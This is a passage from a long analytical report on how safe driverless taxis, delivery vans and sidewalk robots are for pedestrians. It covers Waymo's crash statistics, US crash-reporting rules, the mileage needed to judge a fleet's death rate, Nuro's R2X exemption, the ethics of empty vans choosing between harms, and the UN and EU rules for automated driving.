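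| | Waymo's count | Teoh and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| What they counted | Crashes that injured a pedestrian | All crashes worth reporting to the police |
| Waymo crashes | 7 | 64 |
| Expected from human drivers | 93 | About 203 |
| Reduction | 93% | 68% |
| 95% interval, calculated from the counts | 84% to 97% | 60% to 76% |

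The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two analyses cover different crashes and years, but the results probably also differ partly because IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted for the busy districts where its cars spend their time.

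The companies also write the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar police-reporting test to these descriptions. The model classed 7.5% of the injury crashes as not worth reporting because their descriptions didn't mention the injury. The company had recorded it elsewhere on the form. Human readers could miss some of the same crashes.

Another problem is that many of the driverless cars were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had somebody aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Empty cars don't affect the count of injured pedestrians. A delivery van never has anyone aboard, so its total injury rate would look good partly because it has no occupants to injure, which doesn't make pedestrians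 safer. A van company should therefore publish pedestrian injuries separately.

Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. At least for this fleet, fewer pedestrian injuries haven't come with more rear-end crashes, which some people worry cautious braking will cause.

### What delivery companies publish

No comparable record exists for delivery machines. According to NDTV, the Chinese technology company Meituan's ground vehicles had driven more than 19 million km (11.8 million miles) and completed over 5.5 million outdoor orders by the end of 2025. The article gives no injury count. It also reports that Neolix's vans in Shenzhen send 42 live measurements to a city-run monitoring platform. The city may therefore have enough data on distances and sudden stops to calculate some rates, but it would still need records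 of who was hurt.

A Coco vice president quoted in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) said the company's robots have completed more than a million miles of deliveries. He was explaining why one had gone through a bus shelter, and called the incident the first of its kind. Chicago's 311 line for city services now has a category for robot complaints. Complaints can show where robots get in the way, but their number depends on how many people know about the line and bother to call.

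In the United States, the main source of crash data is the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named, of which there were 106 at the time of the notice. These companies must report a crash on a publicly accessible road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

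The company must report a crash within five days if the vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or wheelchair user, even if nobody was hurt. The same deadline applies if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated or a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes with property damage go into a monthly report.

The order covers a driverless delivery van on a US road if the van's maker or operator is on the list. It probably doesn't cover a sidewalk robot, because it applies to motor vehicles, which federal law defines as vehicles made primarily for public roads. If so, the order wouldn't require the robot's operator to report that the robot had knocked someone over, even at a crossing. It is less clear whether the order covers Coco's newest robot, which also uses streets and bike lanes.

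Another gap in the order is that it requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS points out that Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily but other companies don't, so their crash rates can't be calculated. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, including supervised ones, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can tell whether that was a good record or a bad one. The published evidence may also make the industry look safer than it is, because a company with a bad record has less reason to volunteer its mileage.

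### How many miles would be enough

US roads have about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, counting all road users, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Suppose human drivers kill a national average of 0.23 pedestrians per 100 million miles, about a sixth of that total.

If a fleet kills pedestrians at a rate r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without killing one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, we need that chance to be no more than 5% at the human rate:

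e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 / r = 3.0 / (0.23 / 100 million) ≈ 1.3 billion miles

A single death during the count raises the distance to about 2.1 billion miles, still far below the 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated for their much stricter target.

The test is also hard for a good fleet to pass. A fleet that killed pedestrians at half the human rate would average 1.5 deaths in 1.3 billion miles, with only a 22% chance of having none.

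Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the assumed national rate, human drivers would have killed about 0.6 pedestrians over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so a record with no deaths would be unremarkable. Waymo said in an earlier update that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take about five more years to reach the required 1.3 billion miles. The requirement may be lower, because the national rate includes highways with few pedestrians. If human drivers killed pedestrians three times as often on the city streets where Waymo operates, about 430 million miles would be enough.

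Meituan's 11.8 million miles are less than 1% of the distance needed. If its vehicles had killed nobody over those miles, that would only rule out a death rate more than about 110 times the assumed human rate. The fleet of 30,000 vans from the earlier examples would need almost seven years to drive the full distance.

A fleet can be judged on injuries much sooner than on deaths because injuries are more common. Waymo's estimate of 93 crashes in 271.3 million miles is about 34 per 100 million miles, roughly 150 times the assumed death rate. The table lists the distances needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet does no worse than human drivers.

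| Events during the count | Miles needed, counting pedestrian deaths | Miles needed, counting pedestrian injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 billion | 8.7 million |
| 1 | 2.1 billion | 13.8 million |
| 2 | 2.7 billion | 18.4 million |

Meituan has therefore already driven far enough for a useful test, but there is no published count of injuries. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, Meituan's vehicles would have had about four crashes that injured pedestrians. Having none would be good evidence that they are safer than those drivers, and having ten would be good evidence that they are more dangerous. The rate for human drivers in Chinese cities may be quite different, but it could be estimated from Chinese police records.

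*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that minor collisions were frequent enough for the company to use them to track its progress after 6.1 million miles. Near misses are even more common. Gehrke and colleagues found 40 dangerous encounters with Starship's robots in only 187 hours of video. An operator could find out within weeks whether a software change had made such encounters more frequent.

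However, near misses only predict injuries if the ratio between the two is known. If human drivers have 1,000 near misses for every injury, and a van has half as many near misses per mile but one injury for every 400, the van injures 25% more people per mile. The ratios could easily differ, because a van that handles ordinary encounters smoothly may still fail badly when it doesn't detect someone. The van's logs would also omit near misses with people it never detected, so a city would need roadside cameras to count those.

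### A good average and a good balance

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars hurt fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but much weaker evidence that the company balances safety and speed correctly. The cars' sensors cover every direction at once, and the cars are never driven drunk. Those advantages could make a fleet much safer than human drivers even if it passed parked cars faster than it should.

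Suppose that driving slightly slower would have prevented half of Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes and added one second per mile. Over 271.3 million miles, that adds about 75,000 hours. At $30 an hour, the delay would cost $2.3 million, or roughly $650,000 for each crash prevented. This could well be worth paying if the injuries were serious. If preventing the same crashes added ten seconds per mile, the cost would be $6.5 million per crash, which would be hard to justify if the injuries were only bruises. We can't tell from the total of seven crashes which estimate is closer to the truth. Waymo would have to compare driving at different speeds on similar streets, probably using near misses because it has so few injuries.

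Waymo also doesn't claim that the comparison shows its system is safe enough. It decides that separately, before releasing new software, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low" in its headline about the IIHS study. Waymo replies that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But Waymo's rate is far enough below the average that the exact standard may not matter much. Even if careful drivers injured pedestrians at only a fifth of the average rate, they would have had about 19 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove, still clearly more than Waymo's seven.

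A harder objection is that the average doesn't show who bears the risk. If children would have been hurt in 10 of the 93 expected crashes, and were hurt in 5 of the 7 that happened, crashes injuring pedestrians would have fallen by 93% overall but by only half for children. With so few cases, even that improvement could be due to chance. Waymo's actual breakdown may be very different, but seven crashes are too few to rule out a problem for one group. Human drivers also endanger some people more than others, so an uneven improvement can still leave everyone safer. It would be reasonable to ask for the ages of those hurt, and whether any used a wheelchair, before assuming the average applies to everyone.

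### Easy roads and changing software

A fleet can also get a good average by driving on easy roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's adjustment for location deals with much of this, because the cars are compared with people driving in the same parts of the same cities. There is no adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's cars also haven't driven in much snow.

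The objection is stronger for delivery vans. In Shenzhen's night-time trial, the vans follow set routes along approved corridors when fewer people are about. If a corridor has a fifth as many pedestrians as the average street, a van that was only as safe as a human driver would injure pedestrians at roughly a fifth of the citywide rate per mile, and so would look 80% safer. To avoid this, the city could compare the vans with human drivers on the same corridors at the same hours.

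Companies keep updating their software, so the vehicle being measured also changes during the count. Waymo pools every version, as researchers have often done with earlier technology such as automatic emergency braking. Old software has a limited effect on Waymo's total because more than four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later. Waymo's previous figures, which run to March 2026, list six pedestrian injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, so the following three months added one crash in 50.7 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 12 over that distance.

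That is reassuring about the software of that spring, but the period is too short to detect a moderate increase in risk. If an update doubled the risk to pedestrians, Waymo would expect about three of these crashes in a quarter instead of one or two. Even if the risk hadn't changed, it would have three or more in about one of every six quarters by chance. By the time there were enough injuries to tell that the update was worse, the company would probably have replaced it.

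### From taxis to vans and robots

Waymo's results may not apply even to other driverless taxis. When Jang selected the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the strictest definition, 455 of the 456 involved Waymo, partly because Cruise had filled in the form differently. The record does show that software can drive a car in a large city and injure far fewer pedestrians than people do, but another company's van might have poorer sensors, less cautious settings or a heavy load that lengthens its stopping distance.

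These counts also leave out places where vans do much of their riskiest work. Teoh and colleagues excluded crashes in parking garages and hotel driveways because police records usually omit crashes on private property. This removes only a small part of a taxi's work, but delivery vans reverse around loading docks and warehouse yards every day. If a van backed into a worker there, the comparison might not include the injury. A van operator would also need to record injuries on private land and compare them with those caused by human delivery drivers at similar sites.

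Sidewalk robots need a different comparison, since human drivers don't normally use the sidewalk. One option is to compare the robots' injuries per delivery with those of whatever would otherwise have carried the order. Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve Robotics, told the GRASP Lab article's reporter that every robot trip means one less car trip. If that's true, a robot could bump into people fairly often and still reduce serious injuries, because a car is much more dangerous than a 35 kg machine. But some customers would otherwise have walked to the restaurant, and for those orders any injury the robot causes is an additional one.

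## Whether a vehicle with nobody aboard owes pedestrians more

A delivery van also has nobody inside, unlike the car whose trip it replaces. When a child runs in front of a passenger car, the planner may have to weigh the child's safety against the passengers', because steering into a wall could kill someone in the front seat. An empty van has no passengers to protect, only itself and its goods. The argument is that it should therefore brake harder than a car and steer into property if that spares a person, even if that destroys the van.

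Any extra duty to pedestrians falls on the company, because a machine can't owe anyone anything. The pedestrian's claim to safety is no stronger when the van is empty, since a collision hurts them just as much. But an empty van has no passengers with a competing claim, which matters only where protecting passengers would have been a good reason to put pedestrians at more risk.

### Braking and speed without passengers

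Braking for a pedestrian conflicts with passengers' safety less often than one might expect. On a dry road, tyre grip limits the deceleration of both cars and vans to about 8 or 9 m/s², which a passenger wearing a seat belt can withstand. A van with nobody aboard can't stop much faster than that, but its software can brake hard on weaker evidence of danger, because a false alarm can't hurt anyone inside.

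Suppose a hard stop breaks $20 of groceries, and hitting a person has the expected loss of $580,000 used earlier. If braking would prevent the collision, braking is worthwhile whenever the chance that a person is in the way exceeds 1 in 29,000. Uber held back braking in Tempe because of concern about false alarms. Engineers have less reason to do that when a vehicle has no passengers, although they still have to consider the traffic behind it.

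Delay may also cost less when nobody is aboard. If an hour of an empty van's time costs the operator only $5, instead of the $30 assumed earlier, the minimum chance of a pedestrian stepping out that justifies slowing past parked cars falls from 1 in 17 million to about 1 in 100 million. The cost of delay falls by less if the van holds up other traffic or is carrying a meal that a customer is waiting for.

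### The vehicle Nuro designed

The Californian company Nuro designed the R2X, a small electric van with no seats, no steering wheel and a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h), to deliver goods from local shops. In its *Petition for Exemption from Certain Provisions of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (2018), Nuro claimed that the van could make emergency stops and manoeuvres that wouldn't be plausible with passengers aboard. If a collision was unavoidable, the company added, the van could put the safety of people and occupied vehicles above "its own contents and chassis".

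US rules for low-speed vehicles required some equipment meant for a human driver. Nuro asked to leave out the mirrors and the certified windshield, and to keep the rear camera's image on after the van finished reversing. It argued that mirrors stick out and can hit people, and that a glass windshield needs a heavy, rigid frame. Without that frame, it could build a rounded front from softer materials that would crumple against a pedestrian.

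A soft front helps because the impact accelerates a pedestrian to roughly the van's speed. If the front gives way by 20 cm instead of 10, the average force on them is about half as large. However, the front can't soften their fall onto the road.

Nuro also emphasised the van's low weight, about 1,130 kg without cargo. Low weight mainly protects people in other vehicles, since even a light van far outweighs a pedestrian. The speed limit matters much more for pedestrians. Under the injury formula used earlier, the risk of serious injury is 33% for an impact at 40 km/h and 66% at 55 km/h, the top speed of the Zelos Z10.

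The petition's evidence on reversing was thin. Nuro projected that the R2X could avoid 100% of the crashes in which a vehicle backs over someone, compared with 24 to 33% for a human driver with a wide-angle camera. To estimate how the software would react, Nuro replayed 12 scenes from its own driving records in simulation. The software detected the person or object and avoided a crash every time. But with only 12 scenes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, and the scenes included forward driving.

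### What the regulator concluded

NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) approved all three changes, but on narrow grounds. The agency compared the exempted R2X with an otherwise identical R2X that had the required equipment. Both would run the same software and carry no people, so a certified windshield would protect nobody. The agency concluded that the exemptions wouldn't lower safety, and that leaving off the mirrors might make pedestrians slightly safer.

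NHTSA gave no credit for the crumple zone, because Nuro had supplied no data showing that it worked. The agency's safety finding also didn't depend on how well the software drove, since no federal standard covered that. The exemption is therefore not evidence that the R2X would hurt fewer pedestrians than an ordinary car, or that its software would sacrifice the van to save someone. NHTSA did require regular reports on the driving system and on incidents, and could end the exemption if Nuro broke the terms.

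The exemption covered up to 5,000 vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. DOT green lights Nuro with first ever autonomous vehicle exemption*, but Nuro later changed its business. Wessling (2024), in *Nuro to start licensing its autonomy platform to automotive OEMs*, reported that the company would license its driving software to carmakers for uses including passenger vehicles. WardsAuto reported that Nuro had dropped its plans to build delivery vehicles and run its own fleets. Nuro also abandoned a deal for the Chinese carmaker BYD to mass-produce a later model, the R3. According to Sacra, an investment research company, Uber, Lucid and Nuro plan to deploy more than 20,000 robotaxis that use Nuro's system.

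The change of business doesn't show that a soft, slow van was a bad idea for pedestrians. But a company that licenses only the software doesn't get the soft front or the 40 km/h limit. And if the same software drives both taxis and delivery vans, it has to account for whether anyone is aboard.

### When every option causes harm

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving said that when a collision is unavoidable, software should accept damage to property or animals if this would prevent injury to a person. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, note that the commission defined a dilemma as a choice between two evils with no clearly justifiable trade-off. By that definition, it is not a dilemma when a van with nobody aboard must hit either a child or a wall, provided nobody is behind the wall.

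Surveys about unavoidable crashes mostly ask about harder choices. In the best known, the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, and published the results in 2018. Each scenario showed a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their ages, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

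Respondents most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their preference for pedestrians over passengers was much weaker. That result doesn't carry over to an empty van, because respondents were comparing people with other people, not with parcels. They had also chosen to visit the website, and they knew exactly who would die, information a vehicle's software never has.

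Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a method for choosing in such cases, which they call the Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone on the road has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the likely injury is worse. Each person also has a "valence", a ranking based on how acceptable the public finds it to protect them. In their example, child pedestrians rank highest and adult passengers lowest. A "moral profile" then determines how the vehicle combines claims and valences:

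- Under "risk-averse altruism", it protects the person with the highest valence unless its own passengers would face a severe risk.
- Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence would face a severe risk.

They tested both profiles on a car carrying a child and two adults. The car can hit a child on foot, an oncoming car with two people in it, or a wall.

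| Profile | Choice at 54 km/h | Choice at 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | the child on foot | the wall |
| Threshold egoism | the wall | the child on foot |

The profile names are misleading at the higher speed, where the altruistic car hits the child. Every option at that speed puts somebody at severe risk, so each profile's exception applies and reverses whom the car protects. In a frontal crash, Evans and colleagues treat the risk to passengers as severe if the car's speed changes by more than 28 km/h. A slower car can therefore usually hit a wall without putting its passengers at severe risk, so the empty van's advantage is greatest at higher speeds.

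If the car were an empty van, it should hit the wall rather than the child at both speeds, but the published method wouldn't reliably choose the wall. The software calculates harm to passengers from the change in the vehicle's speed, without checking whether anyone is aboard. If a delivery company used the altruistic profile unchanged, its empty van would hit the child at 54 km/h because the software would still count harm to passengers.

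Setting the passengers' harm to zero isn't enough to fix this. The altruistic profile then selects the option that is safest for the child, but the wall and the oncoming car tie because either way the van has a 10% chance of veering off and hitting the child. The method breaks ties by choosing the option with less harm to the van's own passengers, which is now zero for both, so it doesn't favor the wall over a car with two people in it. Engineers who noticed the problem could solve it by breaking ties according to the harm to everyone else.

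de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, compared three other policies. One minimises total harm, one also penalises unequal harm, and one starts from the most equal option and then improves the position of whoever is worst off. If an empty van can reliably hit a wall and hurt nobody, all three choose the wall, because the harm to every person is zero. For this case, a company doesn't have to settle which moral theory is right.

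The theories disagree again if the van has to hit one of two people outside it, and having no passengers doesn't help with that choice. Ranking people by age, as in the Ethical Valence Theory example, would conflict with the German commission, which rejected any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest that a company could rank types of road user by vulnerability instead.

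Yoo and Slavkovik summarise research in which people wanted other people's driverless cars to behave altruistically but preferred their own to protect them. Delivery vans avoid this difficulty because nobody rides in them, so a company can promise to put pedestrians first without worrying passengers.

Pedestrians may take advantage of that promise. Yoo and Slavkovik propose a mix of cars that put their occupants first and cars that put outsiders first, partly so that pedestrians can't count on every car to stop. Such a mix wouldn't work for vans with no cab, because they have no occupants to protect.

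### When sacrificing the van hurts someone else

Hard braking may injure people behind the van. Suppose the van brakes to a stop from 40 km/h at 8 m/s², and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The driver needs a gap of about 18 m to avoid a collision. If the van brakes at only 4 m/s², about 10 m is enough.

With a 10 m gap and the harder braking, the car hits the stopped van at about 38 km/h. If the car weighs 1,500 kg and the van weighs as much as an R2X, the car's speed changes by about 16 km/h, well below the level that Evans and colleagues call severe. A pedestrian hit at 38 km/h has about a 28% chance of serious injury. Braking hard for a person is therefore usually right even with a car close behind, but the case for it is much weaker if the vehicle behind is a motorcycle. The impact could also push the van about two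 metres forward, into the person it had stopped for.

The traffic behind the van matters more when the software's detection of a person is uncertain. If one hard stop in 100 led to a rear-end crash costing $20,000, each stop would cost an average of $220 instead of the $20 for broken groceries. The van should then brake hard only if the chance of a person being there exceeded about 1 in 2,600. So the software should check what is behind the van before setting the threshold for braking hard.

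Swerving is riskier, because it can bring new people into danger. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. An empty van that swerved this way would have no passengers to endanger, but it would put people in oncoming cars at just as much risk. A parked car may have a child in the back seat. The van should steer into property only if its software has good evidence that nobody is inside or behind it.

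Other drivers may be unwilling to hit a vehicle with nobody aboard. A bus driver in Tallinn braked for a Starship delivery robot that the company could easily have replaced, and passengers were hurt.

The cargo can also make it dangerous to sacrifice the van. Groceries are fairly harmless in a crash, but gas cylinders or industrial chemicals could injure everyone nearby. Even a harmless load might fly out, as an association of US vehicle officials told NHTSA in comments on the R2X. The van's battery is another hazard. Nuro said that the R2X met the federal standard for preventing leaks and electric shocks after a crash, but NHTSA noted that the company hadn't said whether the van met it only at its top speed or also at the higher speeds used in the standard's tests.

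A planner that treats all cargo as property would ignore the danger hazardous loads pose to people. The dispatch system could flag these loads, and the planner could then count the risk of a fire or leak as harm to people. Keeping them off crowded streets would be simpler.

### Blood and urgent medicine

Some deliveries protect life. If a van is carrying blood to a patient who is bleeding heavily, a delay may kill the patient, so the choice is between a risk to pedestrians and a risk to the patient. A single score that combined both risks could justify driving much faster.

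Suppose that each minute of delay raises the patient's chance of dying by one percentage point. Slowing down past 100 m of parked cars adds four seconds to the trip, which raises that chance by about 1 in 1,500. If hitting a pedestrian at the higher speed has a 5% chance of killing them, slowing scores better only where somebody steps out on more than one pass in 75, so the van would keep going at 45 km/h on almost any street.

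When a van carries blood, as when it carries parcels, the pedestrian bears the risk while somebody else gets the benefit. Supporters can argue that anybody might need blood one day, so a rule that lets these vans hurry could make everyone safer overall, which is a better defence than an ordinary parcel service has. But this argument works only if the extra risk to pedestrians is small and fairly evenly spread, and people who live beside a hospital would meet these vans far more often than others.

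The rules for ambulances are a useful compromise. US states generally let the driver of an emergency vehicle exceed the speed limit or pass a red light after slowing down, usually with lights and a siren on, but the driver must still show due regard for everyone's safety. An urgent mission gives the vehicle priority without removing the duty to avoid hitting people. The siren also reduces the danger by giving pedestrians a chance to get out of the way. A delivery van that drove faster would give them no warning.

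Most medical deliveries aren't emergencies, and a company would have an incentive to label too many of them urgent, so a hospital or ambulance service should decide which ones are. Even for urgent deliveries, the hospital or service can often save more time by sending blood earlier, choosing a clearer route or using an ambulance than by letting an unmarked van pass parked cars at 45 km/h.

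## What the law requires of the vehicle

Unless a law gives it special status, a van carrying blood has to follow the same road rules as a van carrying books. Those rules rarely mention deliveries. They deal with a vehicle's progress mainly by requiring it not to obstruct traffic, and they generally put people's safety above progress. But this priority doesn't determine how fast a van may pass parked cars, which usually depends on a definition of acceptable risk or on the speeds used in a test.

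### Two United Nations texts

In June 2026, governments at the UN forum for common vehicle rules voted for two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two share most of their technical content but differ in legal effect. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals.

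No. 26 is a template under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a text, or to explain in writing why it can't.

No. 185 can't be in force before late January 2027. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft, which becomes law unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. Objections on that scale seem unlikely, since the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom all support the text. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the vote that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but that was too early for No. 185.

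Both texts cover goods vehicles, but sidewalk robots appear to be outside both. No. 185 applies to categories N1 to N3, which run from light vans to the heaviest trucks, and to L6 and L7, which are small, light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A van with no cab could fall into either group, depending on its weight. The lightest vans may have to wait for suitable rules on other equipment, because the motorcycle makers' association told the forum in March that its members built no automated L6 or L7 vehicles and that it saw no urgent need to amend the rules for them. No. 26 classifies vehicles differently, but its categories 1 and 2 include goods vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

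Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft of No. 26, quotes the provisions that matter most for pedestrians. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". This is closest to driving by stated assumptions, because compliance depends on what caused the crash. If a van passing parked cars at a legal 45 km/h hits somebody who steps out 12 m ahead, its maker could argue that the van complied.

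Another provision applies no matter who created the danger: "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's design in Tempe would have breached it, because the software braked gently once it could no longer avoid hitting the woman. But the provision has little effect on how fast a van drives while a collision is still avoidable.

Much therefore depends on what counts as causing a collision. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance in May that would require makers to investigate the root cause of any collision during approval testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the proposal, makers would also have to show that they had dealt with the causes wherever the driving system had "played a role". This is broader than legal fault, because driving too fast beside parked cars could count as playing a role even if the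 pedestrian broke a rule by stepping out.

The text also requires that the vehicle not disrupt traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that a vehicle doesn't breach this requirement through normal interactions that make others adjust their speed, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn. A van that waits nine seconds for students to cross would probably comply under this proposal. The eight-minute wait calculated earlier for the busiest quarter of an hour is harder to call normal, and the authorities would have to decide whether it was unreasonable.

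### The competent and careful driver

The UN drafts also require a driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) puts it. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but it is harder to apply because nobody knows how often careful drivers crash.

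In May the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the test, while allowing for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) reports that the proposal accepts more than one method, including comparison with a reference driver and a behaviour-based approach. The choice of method could matter a lot to pedestrians.

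A reference driver is a simple model of how quickly a good driver reacts and how hard they brake. The one in Regulation No. 157, an older UN rule on automated lane keeping, takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after noticing a danger and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². If this driver is travelling at 45 km/h and notices a person the instant they step out 12 m ahead, the car covers more than nine metres before braking starts and hits the person at about 44 km/h.

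The delivery van in the earlier examples hits the same person at 34 km/h, so it does much better than the reference driver, although it would have stopped in time if it had been travelling at 30 km/h. As with Waymo's model driver in Santa Monica, the comparison gives credit for quick reactions but not for a lower speed. The model in No. 157 was also written for motorways, so an authority would need a good reason to accept it on a street with parked cars.

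Under a behaviour-based approach, an assessor would presumably consider whether a careful driver would have been doing 45 km/h there at all. This addresses the choice that matters, but two assessors could easily disagree about the answer. The working party behind the texts submitted a guidance document on both on 13 November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Guidance may reduce such disagreements, but makers will still have to supply most of the numbers because the draft of No. 26 sets no quantitative performance requirements.

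Investigators may also be unable to work out why an end-to-end system, a single neural network that copies human drivers, acted as it did. In October Japan proposed that the UN group identify the issues with such systems and then consider amendments. A maker can test how one of these systems drives past parked cars, but may struggle to explain the cause of a collision as SAE's proposal would require.

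### Life first in the European Union

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for the driving systems of fully automated passenger and goods vehicles that work within a predefined area or along a predefined route. Most delivery vans could fit one of those descriptions. A maker can currently register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, a twentieth of the fleet that Neolix claims. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that cap only for automated valet parking and left the other provisions discussed here unchanged.

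Under the 2022 regulation, a vehicle must adapt to the traffic around it in a safety-oriented way, for instance "by avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic". It must also "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". Read together, these requirements place protecting human life strictly above keeping traffic moving.

The regulation ranks life first in principle, but it sets a threshold that allows about as much danger as human drivers create. The maker has to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations.

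The word "overall" could allow more pedestrian injuries. Suppose ordinary vans injure 10 drivers and 10 pedestrians over some distance, while driverless vans, which carry nobody, injure 15 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries would fall from 20 to 15, but pedestrian injuries would rise by half. On a literal reading, the driverless vans would pass, but an authority could fairly reject that result as contrary to the priority on human life.

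A footnote suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though makers can use another measure if they justify it. If 30,000 vans each drove 28 km a day at an average of 20 km/h, they would operate for about 15 million hours a year, so the limit would allow about 1.5 deaths a year. The fleet would need nearly two years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit.

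Because the limit is per hour, time spent waiting for pedestrians adds to the hours without adding much risk, so vans that often wait can meet the limit more easily. However, the limit also allows a fleet averaging 20 km/h to cause twice as many deaths per kilometre as one averaging 40 km/h, which is lenient on vehicles that are slow only because of traffic.

### The European figures for pedestrians

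Unlike the UN draft, the EU regulation contains numbers. One formula sets out when a vehicle has to avoid a pedestrian who starts to cross. For a van with no standing passengers, it must do so if the time to collision is at least

v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2

where v is the van's speed in metres per second. The 6 is its braking rate in m/s², the 0.1 is the time it takes to start braking, and the 0.3 is the time its brakes take to build up to full force. Multiplying the result by v gives a distance. The formula applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the van's lane.

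If something hides the pedestrian, a separate rule requires the van to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The table gives the results, with the risk of serious injury calculated from the earlier formula.

| Van's speed | Distance at which it must avoid a visible pedestrian | Impact speed allowed with a hidden pedestrian | Risk of serious or fatal injury at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4 m or more | none | none |
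| 30 km/h | 8 m or more | 10 km/h | 3% |
| 45 km/h | 16 m or more | 25 km/h | 11% |
| 60 km/h | 27 m or more | 40 km/h | 33% |

This part of the regulation relies on stated assumptions and, like RSS, excuses a faster van in more cases. If a visible pedestrian starts to cross 12 m ahead, the formula requires a van travelling at 30 km/h to avoid them, but not one travelling at 45 km/h.

The visibility condition excludes many children. A child running at 10 km/h covers two metres in 0.72 seconds, which is more than the gap between many parked cars and a passing van. In those cases, the rule on hidden pedestrians would apply instead.

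That rule doesn't specify how far ahead the pedestrian appears. If a child appears five metres ahead of a van travelling at 45 km/h, even instant braking at 9 m/s² wouldn't slow the van by 20 km/h before it reached the child. With the regulation's own braking figures, the van could slow by that much only if it had been travelling at about 23 km/h or less. An authority that enforced the rule for a child at five metres would therefore be setting a low speed limit beside parked cars. The regulation lets authorities take guidance from Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, so the distance in its test scenarios may determine how slowly vans have to drive.

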